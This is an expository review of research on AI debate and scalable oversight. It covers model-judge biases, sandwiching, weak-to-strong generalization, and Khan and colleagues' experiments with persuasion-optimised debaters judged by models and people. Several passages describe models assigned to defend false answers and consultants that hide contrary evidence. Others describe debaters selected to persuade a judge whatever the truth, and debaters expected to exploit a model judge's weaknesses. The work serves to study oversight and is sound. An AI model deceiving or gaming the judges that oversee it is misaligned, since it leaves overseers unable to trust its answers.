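The researchers wrote 80 two-part questions in areas such as writing, mathematics and coding, and collected answers from six models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers also took 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and choose the better reply.

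GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, and two people agreed 81% of the time. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Agreement was highest when one model was clearly better and fell to about 70% when the two were close.

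Zheng and colleagues also looked for biases:

- **Position.** Given two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 was consistent 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. Most judges favoured whichever answer came first.
- **Length.** The researchers padded 23 answers by rephrasing a list and adding it to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.
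- **Their own answers.** GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. The data were too limited to show that this was favouritism.
- **Mathematics.** GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included an answer that it had worked out separately.

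Some of these biases have simple remedies, such as asking twice with the order reversed. People have similar biases, and the workers in the Parrish studies also preferred longer arguments.

The mathematics result matters most for debate. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but reading a wrong answer misled it. A debate judge always reads at least one argument for a wrong answer, written to be convincing.

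High agreement with people on chatbot answers doesn't make a model a good substitute for a human debate judge. Zheng and colleagues measured whether GPT-4 and people preferred the same answers, mostly when no one was trying to deceive them. Researchers running a debate experiment need to know whether the same false argument would fool both. Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, and preference votes can't reveal this because there is no correct answer to check them against.

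Newer tests have replaced this one. *JudgeBench* (2024), for example, is a benchmark for comparing several types of model judge. *FairJudge* (2026) calls the use of model judges practical in its literature review but lists their robustness as an open problem.

### From sandwiching to weak supervisors

The other line of research began with human participants. In sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts train or prompt a model that knows more about a task than they do but less than the experts who check the result.

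Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. They replaced the experts with an answer key and had the non-experts chat with an AI assistant rather than train it. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from either MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, or QuALITY with a five-minute limit.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
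| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with assistant, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. They learned to ask it for quotes they could look up, and to clear the conversation and ask again when they doubted an answer. But on MMLU, their average confidence rose 26 points, from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only 18 points. When the four voters' combined confidence was at the top of the scale, they were right 81% of the time.

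The results come from only four people per test. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each of the two tests and excluded the best one, who had scored far higher than the others without help. The design needs participants who know less than the model, but excluding the top scorers also made it harder to find cases where the assistant was no help. The assistant was trying to be useful, so the study didn't test whether people can resist a system that is trying to mislead them.

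In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which studied how people might supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Since no such systems existed, they had a weak model supervise a strong one, with the weak model standing in for people. They noted that this resembled sandwiching, which uses weak and strong humans.

The experiment had three steps:

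1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, including the mistakes it made.
2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling the large model had closed:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

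If the weak model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%, then the large model trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap. If it had copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, it would have recovered none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap under a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size.

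Results were worst on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. Models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback alone would probably work poorly for superhuman systems.

They listed speed as an advantage of the method, since it "does not require working with humans". They acknowledged that weak models may make different mistakes from people, and suggested checking the analogy by having third-grade children supervise a strong model.

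Their weak model only supplied labels and never read an argument or decided between two sides, so the results show what a strong model learns from a flawed teacher, but not how a weak judge behaves in a debate. A developer would need to know both before using a weak judge's verdicts as rewards. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later qualified the optimism. It derives bounds on the strong model's errors and finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak model and the training objective, because a strong model trained for too long starts to fit the weak model's mistakes.

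Debate researchers could use the work's analogy, in which a weak model stands in for a person. They soon applied it by having weak models judge strong debaters.

### Debate without people at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes experiments to learn whether models at the level of Claude 2, Anthropic's main model that year, were good enough for research on debate. The agenda behind the work described the judge as "generally a human or, in some cases, an LLM", but in these experiments the judge was always a language model.

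Only the debaters could read the QuALITY story. Both they and the judge started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, so the judge was about as capable as the debaters. Each debater wrote one opening argument without seeing the other's, because in Anthropic's earlier attempts the models had failed to engage with their opponents. Software checked every quote against the story, and the judge was told to trust only quotes that passed.

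Radhakrishnan made the debaters more persuasive in two ways. In "best-of-N" sampling, a debater wrote N arguments and the program kept the one that made the judge most confident in the debater's answer. In reinforcement learning, one model wrote an argument for each answer, and the judge scored both answers. The argument for the higher-scoring answer received a reward equal to the gap between the scores, and the other received a penalty of the same size. Each method won the debaters more votes, and the two worked better together. The reward also included a score from a preference model, which predicts how much people will like a text, but Radhakrishnan later found that training worked about as well without it. The judge's part of the reward depended only on its scores, so a winning argument for a false answer received as much from the judge as one that won by the same margin for a true answer.

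Radhakrishnan trained the judge to pick the correct answer after reading both arguments, using 1,586 questions and keeping 500 others for testing. For comparison, Radhakrishnan also trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments.

| Stage of training | Judge who reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Step 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| Step 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

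Reading the arguments added about 6 points at the start and about 11 at the end. The first column pools debates by every version of the debater, so the increase reflects what the judge learned.

The blind judge's scores are surprisingly high, since guessing between two answers should give about 50%. The human judges in New York had started close to 50–50, although on questions chosen to be harder. Claude 2 may have remembered some of the stories, as Michael and colleagues had warned a model judge could, or found clues in the wording of the answers. Either way, much of the final 77.7% didn't come from the debate. Radhakrishnan didn't test consultancy, so it is also unclear whether having an opponent helped or whether one set of quotes and arguments would have done as well.

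The New York study had suggested that better debaters make judges more accurate. Radhakrishnan found no strong effect of that kind when the two sides were equally skilled, and thought the limits of current models were the likely reason. When one side was stronger, it often won whether or not its answer was right. The trained judge was fooled less often than the untrained one, but still had clear room to improve.

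The only human check was an informal one by Radhakrishnan, who read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written them. He thought that training had taught the debaters to find better evidence and better ways to argue for their answers. This is some evidence that they weren't just learning tricks that worked on Claude 2. But one expert's opinion of the arguments can't show whether people who haven't read the story would reach the right answer more often. Radhakrishnan listed experiments with human judges as a next step, and a few months later Khan and colleagues showed people debates by models that they had optimised to persuade a model judge.

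## Debaters optimized to persuade a model judge, early 2024

Anthropic's 2023 work left open whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. In February 2024 Khan and colleagues, who included Radhakrishnan and Bowman, reported that they do. The team made twenty debaters of varying skill from four existing models, without further training, and ranked them by how often a model judge voted for them. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters ranked higher. People also judged some of the debates and did better than the model judges, but most of the evidence about persuasiveness comes from model judges.

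### Three rounds about a hidden story

The questions again came from QuALITY, but only from its science-fiction stories, which have a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Khan and colleagues kept questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous, but that fewer than half of the readers with limited time had answered correctly. They paired each right answer with the wrong answer that readers had named the best decoy. As in the 2023 studies, only the debaters could read the story.

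A debate lasted three rounds. In each round both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could see the other's newest argument. They were told to set out the context and their case in round one, attack the opponent's argument in round two and answer the opponent's criticism in round three. Each argument had to be between 70 and 150 words. A consultant could write up to 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words of argument in either format, and debate couldn't do better just by supplying more text. A copy of GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, asked the consultant questions between its turns.

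As at Anthropic, a program checked the quotes against the story, and the judge had instructions to trust only verified ones. At first, though, the judge gave unverified quotes just as much weight. Khan and colleagues found this when they relabelled one side's genuine quotes as unverified in finished debates on 150 questions, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote the instructions, accuracy fell when they relabelled the correct side's quotes and rose when they relabelled the incorrect side's.

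A genuine quote can still mislead. One question asked what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. The right answer was that she goes looking for uranium with her neighbour Eddie, finds nothing and has lunch with him. The wrong answer was that he teaches her about isotopes on the hike. The debater defending the wrong answer quoted Eddie's explanation of isotopes word for word. Its opponent replied that Eddie gives this explanation over dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The program could confirm that the quoted words were in the story, but not that they came from the right scene.

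The judges were GPT-4-Turbo, its weaker predecessor GPT-3.5-Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, and Mixtral, an openly available model from Mistral. Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each judge decided every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive mainly by best-of-N sampling, which Radhakrishnan had also used. In each round it worked as follows:

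1. The debater wrote N arguments for its answer, for example 16.
2. The program checked the quotes in each one.
3. It put each argument into a mock debate against a stock reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. A preference model, which hadn't read the story either, received almost the same instructions as the judge and had to name the better answer with a single letter. The program recorded the probability that the model gave to the debater's letter.
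5. The argument with the highest probability went into the real debate.

In one example, a debater argued that the narrator of a story distrusts a man posing as an alien. The preference model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% given one draft and 95.4% given another, so the program discarded the second draft.

None of these steps uses the correct answer, so a developer could apply the procedure to questions that nobody can answer yet, which is where debate is supposed to be useful. The preference model was normally GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge, so the procedure selects whatever persuades the judge, for the false side as much as for the true one.

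The other method was critique and refinement. A critic model that had read the story wrote several short critiques of the debater's argument, for example pointing out a repeated quote or suggesting a better one. The debater then rewrote its argument using the critique that a preference model rated most helpful. This made debaters more persuasive, but best-of-N worked better for the same number of model calls. Khan and colleagues concluded that it is easier for a model to recognise a good argument than to write a critique that improves one.

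### Rating debaters without an answer key

Khan and colleagues advised against using judge accuracy as the score for improving debaters. The models they used had been through RLHF, which moderately rewards honesty, and they often conceded when assigned a false answer. A debater that always conceded on the false side would give its judge 100% accuracy, but it would be no help on a question it couldn't answer itself, because it wouldn't know when to concede. In one trial, the researchers gave the false side tips on deception. Accuracy rose, but usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

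The researchers scored debaters by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides, and the researchers averaged the two results. A debater that concedes whenever it is assigned the false answer loses about half its debates, so it can't score well.

To compare debaters that never met, they converted win rates into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings E₁ and E₂, the formula predicts that debater 1 will win this share of their debates:

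win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In one match judged by GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 choosing the best of four drafts won 59.9% of the time against Claude 2.1 writing a single draft. Under the Elo formula, equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, and a 59.9% win rate corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.599 ÷ 0.401), or about 70 points.

A single match is a noisy measurement, so Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best fit all the matches, with single-draft Claude 2.1 fixed at zero. Across three judges, the four-draft version was rated 79. That rating implies it would beat the single-draft version 61% of the time, and its actual win rate averaged 58% over the three judges.

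The tournament had 20 debaters, built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 with different amounts of sampling and critique. It used 291 questions and ran for four rounds, each pairing debaters of similar standing. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of sampling. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts finished first across the three judges with a rating of 141, while GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts was rated −60. Increasing the drafts from 16 to 32 brought no further gain.

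These ratings measure only persuasion. To find out whether right answers were easier to defend, Khan and colleagues used the answer key to rate each debater separately on defending right and wrong answers. Nearly every debater was more persuasive with the right answer, and the difference was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings.

That difference determines the judge's accuracy when a debater meets a copy of itself. If both of its ratings rise by 100 points, the formula predicts no change in accuracy, so greater persuasiveness helps the judge only if it helps the true side more. A difference of 100 points between the two ratings predicts 64% accuracy, and a difference of 200 points predicts 76%.

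### Accuracy with better debaters and better consultants

Khan and colleagues then had copies of the same model debate each other. The table shows how often a GPT-4-Turbo judge chose the right answer when the debaters and consultants were also GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts.

| What the judge had | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% |
| Consultancy | 54% |
| Debate | 76% |
| The whole story | 92.5% |

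Without help, the judge did no better than guessing, so it probably didn't remember the stories, though Claude 2 may have remembered them in Anthropic's experiment. The table covers only 47 questions, so the gap between consultancy and no help is about three questions, and the gap between debate and consultancy is about ten. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate again beat consultancy with every judge and closed about 60% of the gap between judging without help and judging after reading the story.

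To test the effect of persuasiveness, the researchers had each debater from the tournament debate itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy rose steadily with the debater's rating. This held for GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although the drafts had been chosen to appeal to GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues called the result "weak evidence" that optimal play in debate leads to the truth.

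By contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because sampling helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The researchers argued that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, so the most room for improvement was in defending wrong ones, where more drafts gave the model more chances to find a deceptive argument.

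The same explanation should apply to debaters, which were the same models with the same training, but among debaters the side arguing for the correct answer gained more. Unlike a consultant, a debater faces an opponent that has read the story and may quote a passage contradicting a misleading argument that would work in consultancy. Khan and colleagues didn't test the opponent's effect separately, but the difference between debate and consultancy is hard to explain without it.

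Stronger judges were more accurate at every level of debater skill, and their verdicts showed bigger differences between debaters. GPT-3.5-Turbo with 8 drafts won 18% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, 25% when Claude 2.1 was, and 30% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. A poor judge rewards good arguments less reliably, which matters if its verdicts are used to improve the debaters.

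Khan and colleagues concluded that debate "is robust to variation in judge skill," but some of their other statements make that hard to accept. They advised other researchers to use a judge at least as capable as GPT-4-Turbo, because trivial features of an argument easily misled weaker ones. Valentine, a co-author, later wrote that debate had helped Claude 2.1 only slightly and had shown no clear benefit for GPT-3.5-Turbo. That looks more like the threshold Irving and Askell suspected in 2019, below which a judge gets little from debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo also became much less accurate when debates went beyond two rounds.

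The researchers found several ways to improve the judge:

- **Voting.** Taking the majority of three verdicts by GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy on debates by about four points. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy slightly.
- **Examples.** Showing GPT-4-Turbo a few debates between people, with the right answers, added about six points.
- **Training.** Michael and colleagues had proposed training a model judge on human decisions. Khan and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 569 examples from the New York debates. The judge improved when it learned to give only the correct answer, but got worse when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

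The researchers also tried choosing the drafts with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Accuracy with the GPT-4-Turbo judge fell, and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy weakened. They attributed this to the two models' different preferences. GPT-4-Base was also a poor judge that strongly favoured one position, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a mismatch. Still, as with BERT and human readers in 2019, an argument chosen to persuade one judge may be less effective with another, even when both are versions of GPT-4.

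### Why the true side gained more

Khan and colleagues explained their main result by saying that selecting for the judge's approval improves arguments for right answers more than arguments for wrong ones. Their experiments suggest that this effect depends on at least three features of the set-up, and they did not claim that it holds everywhere.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of the verified quotes by running debates and consultancies in which speakers could use only quotes, only arguments, or both, as in the main experiment. GPT-4-Turbo judged them all. It was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate when it saw both, and least accurate when it saw only arguments, because a speaker with a wrong answer could then lie more easily. The speakers' arguments therefore helped the wrong side, and the right side's advantage came mostly from the quotes. The researchers kept both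 in the main experiment because people find quotes with arguments more natural to read and because that is closer to how people use language models.

The pattern resembles what Parrish and colleagues found in 2022, when quotes helped human readers and arguments added nothing. It also suggests that persuasion in this tournament depended on quotes. Within each model, the better debaters used more verified quotes and longer ones, while the weaker debaters invented more of theirs. If persuading the judge largely meant finding a good passage, that may explain why the true side benefited more, because a story usually contains more support for the right answer. When neither side can cite a text that the judge trusts, persuasion might have to rely on style and confidence, which a liar can produce just as well. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that, without the quote check, the wrong side could invent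 a different story and the judge couldn't detect it.

The 2018 case for debate relies on long exchanges, but when Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds, the model judges did best after one or two. They chose three because a debater needs that many to criticise its opponent and then defend itself. They suspected that extra rounds helped the dishonest debater because the honest one kept choosing poor quotes, and thought that better quotes might fix this. Letting a model judge question the debaters didn't help either. Much of the benefit came from the evidence in the first rounds, so these experiments are a weak test of whether debaters can expose a lie by replying to each other.

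The result also depends on the models' earlier training. RLHF had trained them towards honesty, and they conceded when defending false answers. Khan and colleagues worked hard on prompts to prevent this, and one small wording change led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. An advantage for the true side may partly reflect the debaters' reluctance to lie. The researchers said it was unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, and they thought models trained only to be helpful would debate better on some other tasks.

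Best-of-N sampling doesn't remove this reluctance, because it only chooses among arguments the model was already likely to write, and 16 drafts cover few of those. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can lead it to arguments it would almost never have produced before. Khan and colleagues wrote that their findings indicate "that optimising for persuasiveness can lead to more truthful models", but they hadn't trained any model this way. The tournament shows that a modest amount of selection helped the honest side, but not what extensive training would do.

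Finally, the main comparison had a gap in information only, because GPT-4-Turbo was judging copies of itself.

### How far the claim generalizes

Khan and colleagues tried other kinds of question before they settled on questions about stories hidden from the judge. In one set of tests, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten benchmarks, such as the exam questions in MMLU, with no text hidden. Debate did worse on nine of them than having GPT-4 answer alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On GPQA, a set of science questions written by specialists, GPT-4 lacked the knowledge to argue well for either answer.

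The researchers also tested a gap in capability, with GPT-4 as debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as judge. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than without them. The researchers suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. Another problem was that it is hard to write a convincing proof of a false mathematical result, and debaters assigned to defend one often admitted the error.

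Khan and colleagues described these failures in an appendix and recommended QuALITY to other researchers partly because its wrong answers are easy to defend with quotes. That is a reasonable criterion, since a debate experiment needs two sides that can both argue. But they chose the task after seeing debate fail on others, so the size of the improvement on QuALITY is weak evidence of how much debate would help on other tasks.

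This was the main complaint when the authors announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. One reader liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the findings by saying that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions." The reader wanted the abstract to mention QuALITY and the debaters' extra knowledge, and argued that the authors had found a case where debate works well, rather than picking an interesting task and finding that debate worked. The reader suggested a more natural test in which a notably weaker model would judge debates on physics questions, with the judge's own attempt at the problem as the baseline.

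Another reader objected that the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, states a general law. Many people will read only the title, this reader argued, and someone working on AI policy could conclude that persuasive models are good for truth in general. Changing "leads" to "led" would have been enough to fix this. The reader who had criticised the abstract found the title acceptable, since titles have little room for caveats.

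Replying to the criticism of the abstract, Valentine agreed that it needed a caveat and that researchers had to test debate on other kinds of question. He confirmed that the group had tested the link between persuasiveness and accuracy only on QuALITY, and said he would like to see others try to replicate it elsewhere. But he didn't regard the failures as strong evidence against debate, because the group had spent only a few weeks on those tasks and hadn't trained any models. He also thought that having GPT-4 debate itself to improve its own answers was a poor test of supervision, which requires a weaker judge to oversee stronger debaters. He said it would count against debate if a GPT-4 judge gained nothing from debates between GPT-5 models on tasks where GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4.

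The version of 25 July 2024 has a revised abstract, in which the sentence about consistent help begins with "On the QuALITY comprehension task" and an earlier sentence adds that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters. The abstract in the conference proceedings, published the same month, still has the original wording, and the title is the same in both. The revised abstract still contains the unqualified claim that optimising debaters for persuasiveness helps judges identify the truth, although Valentine said they had tested this only on QuALITY.

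The improvement in accuracy on short stories seems fairly easy to reproduce. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a course project by Fleming, reported that debate beat consultancy and no assistance even without optimising the debaters for persuasiveness. This supports the comparison between the methods but doesn't test the persuasiveness result, and later attempts to find that result on other tasks have been less successful.

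Valentine also expected that debaters who knew their judge was a language model would try strange strategies aimed at the model's weaknesses. He said he wouldn't be surprised if these worked so well that persuasiveness no longer correlated with accuracy. That result wouldn't have changed his view of debate much, because he thought language models were far more vulnerable to such attacks than people are.

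## The same debates put to human judges, early 2024

Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates and consultancies generated by their most persuasive model, GPT-4-Turbo, which chose the best of 16 drafts in each round. The 21 judges hadn't read the stories. The table compares them with GPT-4-Turbo as a judge.

| What the judge had | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
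| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | 89% (borrowed estimate) | 92.5% |

Both human and model judges did best with debate, then consultancy, then no help. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges and by 22 points with the model judge, so a study using only the model judge would have shown the same order but an advantage for debate more than twice as large.

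### Recruiting and training the judges

The researchers hired 30 fluent English speakers with good reasoning skills through Pareto, a company that supplies annotators, and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week each person judged 24 easy practice questions about articles from *Slate* magazine and saw the right answer after each one. In the second week they each judged 24 hard questions about science-fiction stories and got no feedback. The researchers wanted to know whether people who practise on easy questions with known answers can then judge hard questions whose answers are not known.

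The researchers then kept 21 of the 30 recruits. They dropped everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the group's consensus, and everyone whose written explanations they had rated as low quality. They did this without the answer key, since a developer won't have one for the questions that matter. When they checked the key afterwards, ranking the recruits by accuracy gave much the same order as ranking them by agreement.

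Irving and Askell had asked in 2019 whether researchers could pick out good judges without knowing the right answers, and this result suggests that they sometimes can. The filter depends on the majority usually being right. On a question where most people share a mistaken belief, it would remove the few who are right. These debates were about stories from the 1950s to the 1970s that the judges had probably never read, so they had few prior beliefs to be wrong about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) later studied people with strong views on COVID-19 and climate change.

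The remaining judges also had to learn to state their confidence. During practice, the researchers had shown each person a score that rewards honest probabilities, but many concluded that they could best raise it by claiming maximum confidence every time. The researchers removed the score and had everyone play a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus for an hour or two.

The judges then worked through seven trial batches over five weeks, while the researchers varied the models, prompts and length of arguments. The final test took four weeks and produced 953 judgements on 47 questions, or about 20 per question. Including the practice and side experiments, the researchers collected 6,476 judgements, which took more than a thousand hours and so cost at least $35,000 in wages. Each person could judge only one question per story, which left 200 usable questions for all the human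 experiments. A model judge keeps no memory of earlier stories, so the researchers could give it the same 400 questions repeatedly.

### Debate with and without the judge's questions

Each question came in four formats. In static debate, the judge read a finished three-round transcript and gave a verdict. In interactive debate, the judge could comment or ask questions after each of the first two rounds, and the debaters saw what the judge wrote. Consultancy also had static and interactive versions, and in the static one GPT-4-Turbo had already asked the consultant questions. Each judge saw a question in only one format, and no two judges saw the same transcript, even when they had the same question and format.

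Debate beat consultancy in both the static and interactive formats. The difference was clearly significant in the static formats (p = 0.001) but only just significant in the interactive ones (p = 0.048). The 953 judgements cover only 47 questions, and judgements of the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the effective sample is smaller than 953. But debate also won in every trial batch that included both debate and consultancy, and each batch used different questions, so its advantage is unlikely to come from the choice of questions.

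Letting judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. Questions had seemed to matter in the 2019 computer-science debates. Judges who hadn't read the story may not have known which passages to ask for, or three rounds of prompted attack and defence may already have covered most of what they would have asked. The result comes from short debates about a text the judge couldn't see, so it is weak evidence about debates where the judge needs someone to explain a step of reasoning.

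Every model judge had done worse when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters.

### How much of the gap people closed

Burns and colleagues had measured how much of the distance between a weak model and its ceiling training recovered. Khan and colleagues adapted the measure to judges:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − no help) ÷ (full text − no help)

Each term is the judge's accuracy. For GPT-4-Turbo judging debates on the 47 questions, before rounding, this gives (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or 62%. For people it gives (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or 97%. On these figures, people who read a debate did almost as well as people who read the story. In consultancy the model recovered 13% of its gap and people recovered 62% of theirs, so people recovered as large a share with a single, possibly dishonest adviser as the model did with a debate.

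The 97% depends heavily on the 89% ceiling. Khan and colleagues never had their judges read the stories, so they took the ceiling from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the reading test. In that study, three new readers answered each of 367 questions about 20 texts, and the majority's answer matched the official one 89.1% of the time on the hard questions.

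The ceiling for judges in the debate experiment could be higher or lower than that test suggests. Readers in the test chose among four answers, while the judges chose between two, which is easier. The test's 367 questions also included some that careful readers had disputed, whereas Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so they expected 89% to be a lower bound. But 89.1% is the score of three people voting. If readers made mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 80% of the time for a majority to reach that score. Readers tend to get the same questions wrong, so a single reader probably scored between 80% and 89% on that test.

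The 60% floor has a different problem, which is that the researchers measured it on 24 other questions, in a separate experiment in January after the main test had begun. Question batches vary in difficulty, and human accuracy in static debates ranged from 86% to 92% across batches, although the debaters changed too. If the wording of the answers revealed more about which was correct in the batch of 24, the floor would be higher without the judges being any better. All three terms should therefore come from the same questions, as they did for the model judge. The table shows how the human figure changes under other assumptions, with debate accuracy fixed at 88%.

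| Accuracy with the full story | Gap recovered if people score 60% without help | Gap recovered if people score 50% without help |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 97% | 97% |
| 95% | 80% | 84% |
| 100% | 70% | 76% |

Even the lowest of these is above the model's 62%, so people probably closed more of their gap than the model did. How much more is uncertain, and "nearly all of it" is the most favourable reading.

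Both kinds of judge gained about 28 percentage points from debate. The difference in the recovered share comes from their starting points and the ceilings, which is another reason not to rely on it too much.

### Where people went wrong

People chose the wrong answer 161 times in the final test, in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant part of the story for each one, and recorded every error that contributed. These were the main ones:

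| Cause | Failed consultancies | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 74% | – |
| Speaker with the right answer chose poor quotes | 13% | 67% |
| Honest debater didn't answer the opponent's points | – | 26% |
| Quotes could hardly show the right answer | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |

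A dishonest consultant could quote only the passages that fitted its answer. When a judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, she couldn't tell whether it was missing from the story or the consultant was hiding it. Judges differed widely in how well they handled dishonest consultants, but less in how well they judged debates.

In most failed debates, the honest debater made a mistake, often overlooking a quote that would have settled the question. Khan and colleagues concluded that the debaters were now limiting human judges' accuracy. But the model judge was wrong in 24% of debates by the same debater on the same 47 questions, twice as often as people, so at least half of its errors came from how it read the arguments.

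Some human mistakes have no obvious counterpart in a model. In 4% of the failed debates, the explanation showed that the judge had meant to pick the other answer, and a quarter of the failed debates involved inattention. These are ordinary errors for tired or hurried people, and a second reader would catch many of them.

### Confidence, length, position and quotes

People were underconfident in debates: they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo, tested on the same transcripts, was overconfident in every format. This matters if a developer wants to act only on verdicts the judge is sure of. When the researchers discarded human verdicts in static debate with less than 75% confidence, 65% remained, and 94% of those were correct. GPT-4-Turbo's most confident verdicts in consultancy were still often wrong.

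However, confidence was measured differently for people and for the model. People chose a percentage in steps of five, up to 95%, and could not choose 50%. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter A or B when it had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. The human judges had also just had calibration training. Judges in New York a year earlier, who judged debates between people, had been overconfident when they were more than 90% sure. The underconfidence may therefore reflect this group and its instructions more than human judges in general. Model judges aren't always overconfident either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes a calibrated judge trained on the same reading test.

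Model judges also favoured longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues told debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the wordier debaters as more persuasive even when their arguments were worse, so the researchers limited length in the main experiment. Answer position also swayed the model judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo most of all, and they relied on unverified quotes until the researchers rewrote the instructions.

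Human judges compare better with models on some of these biases than on others. GPT-4-Turbo had about as much position bias as people when both had a transcript to read, and people were more biased than usual when they had to guess without one. The clear difference was between people and the weaker models. There is no equivalent test of length bias in the human judges, but in a survey of 16 of them, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge. Crowdworkers in the 2022 studies had also favoured longer arguments. In the same survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, which the website showed in green if verified and yellow if not. Unverified quotes contributed to almost none of the human judges' errors, but the colours made them hard to miss, while the model had to notice a tag in the text.

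The survey also suggests that people made more use of the later rounds than models did. None of the 16 said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

### Combining verdicts and imitating human reasoning

Pooling verdicts helped human judges much more than it had helped the model judge, which gained only about four points in debate from a majority vote of three. With up to six human judges per debate question, weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling also helped human judges in consultancy, where it hadn't helped the model.

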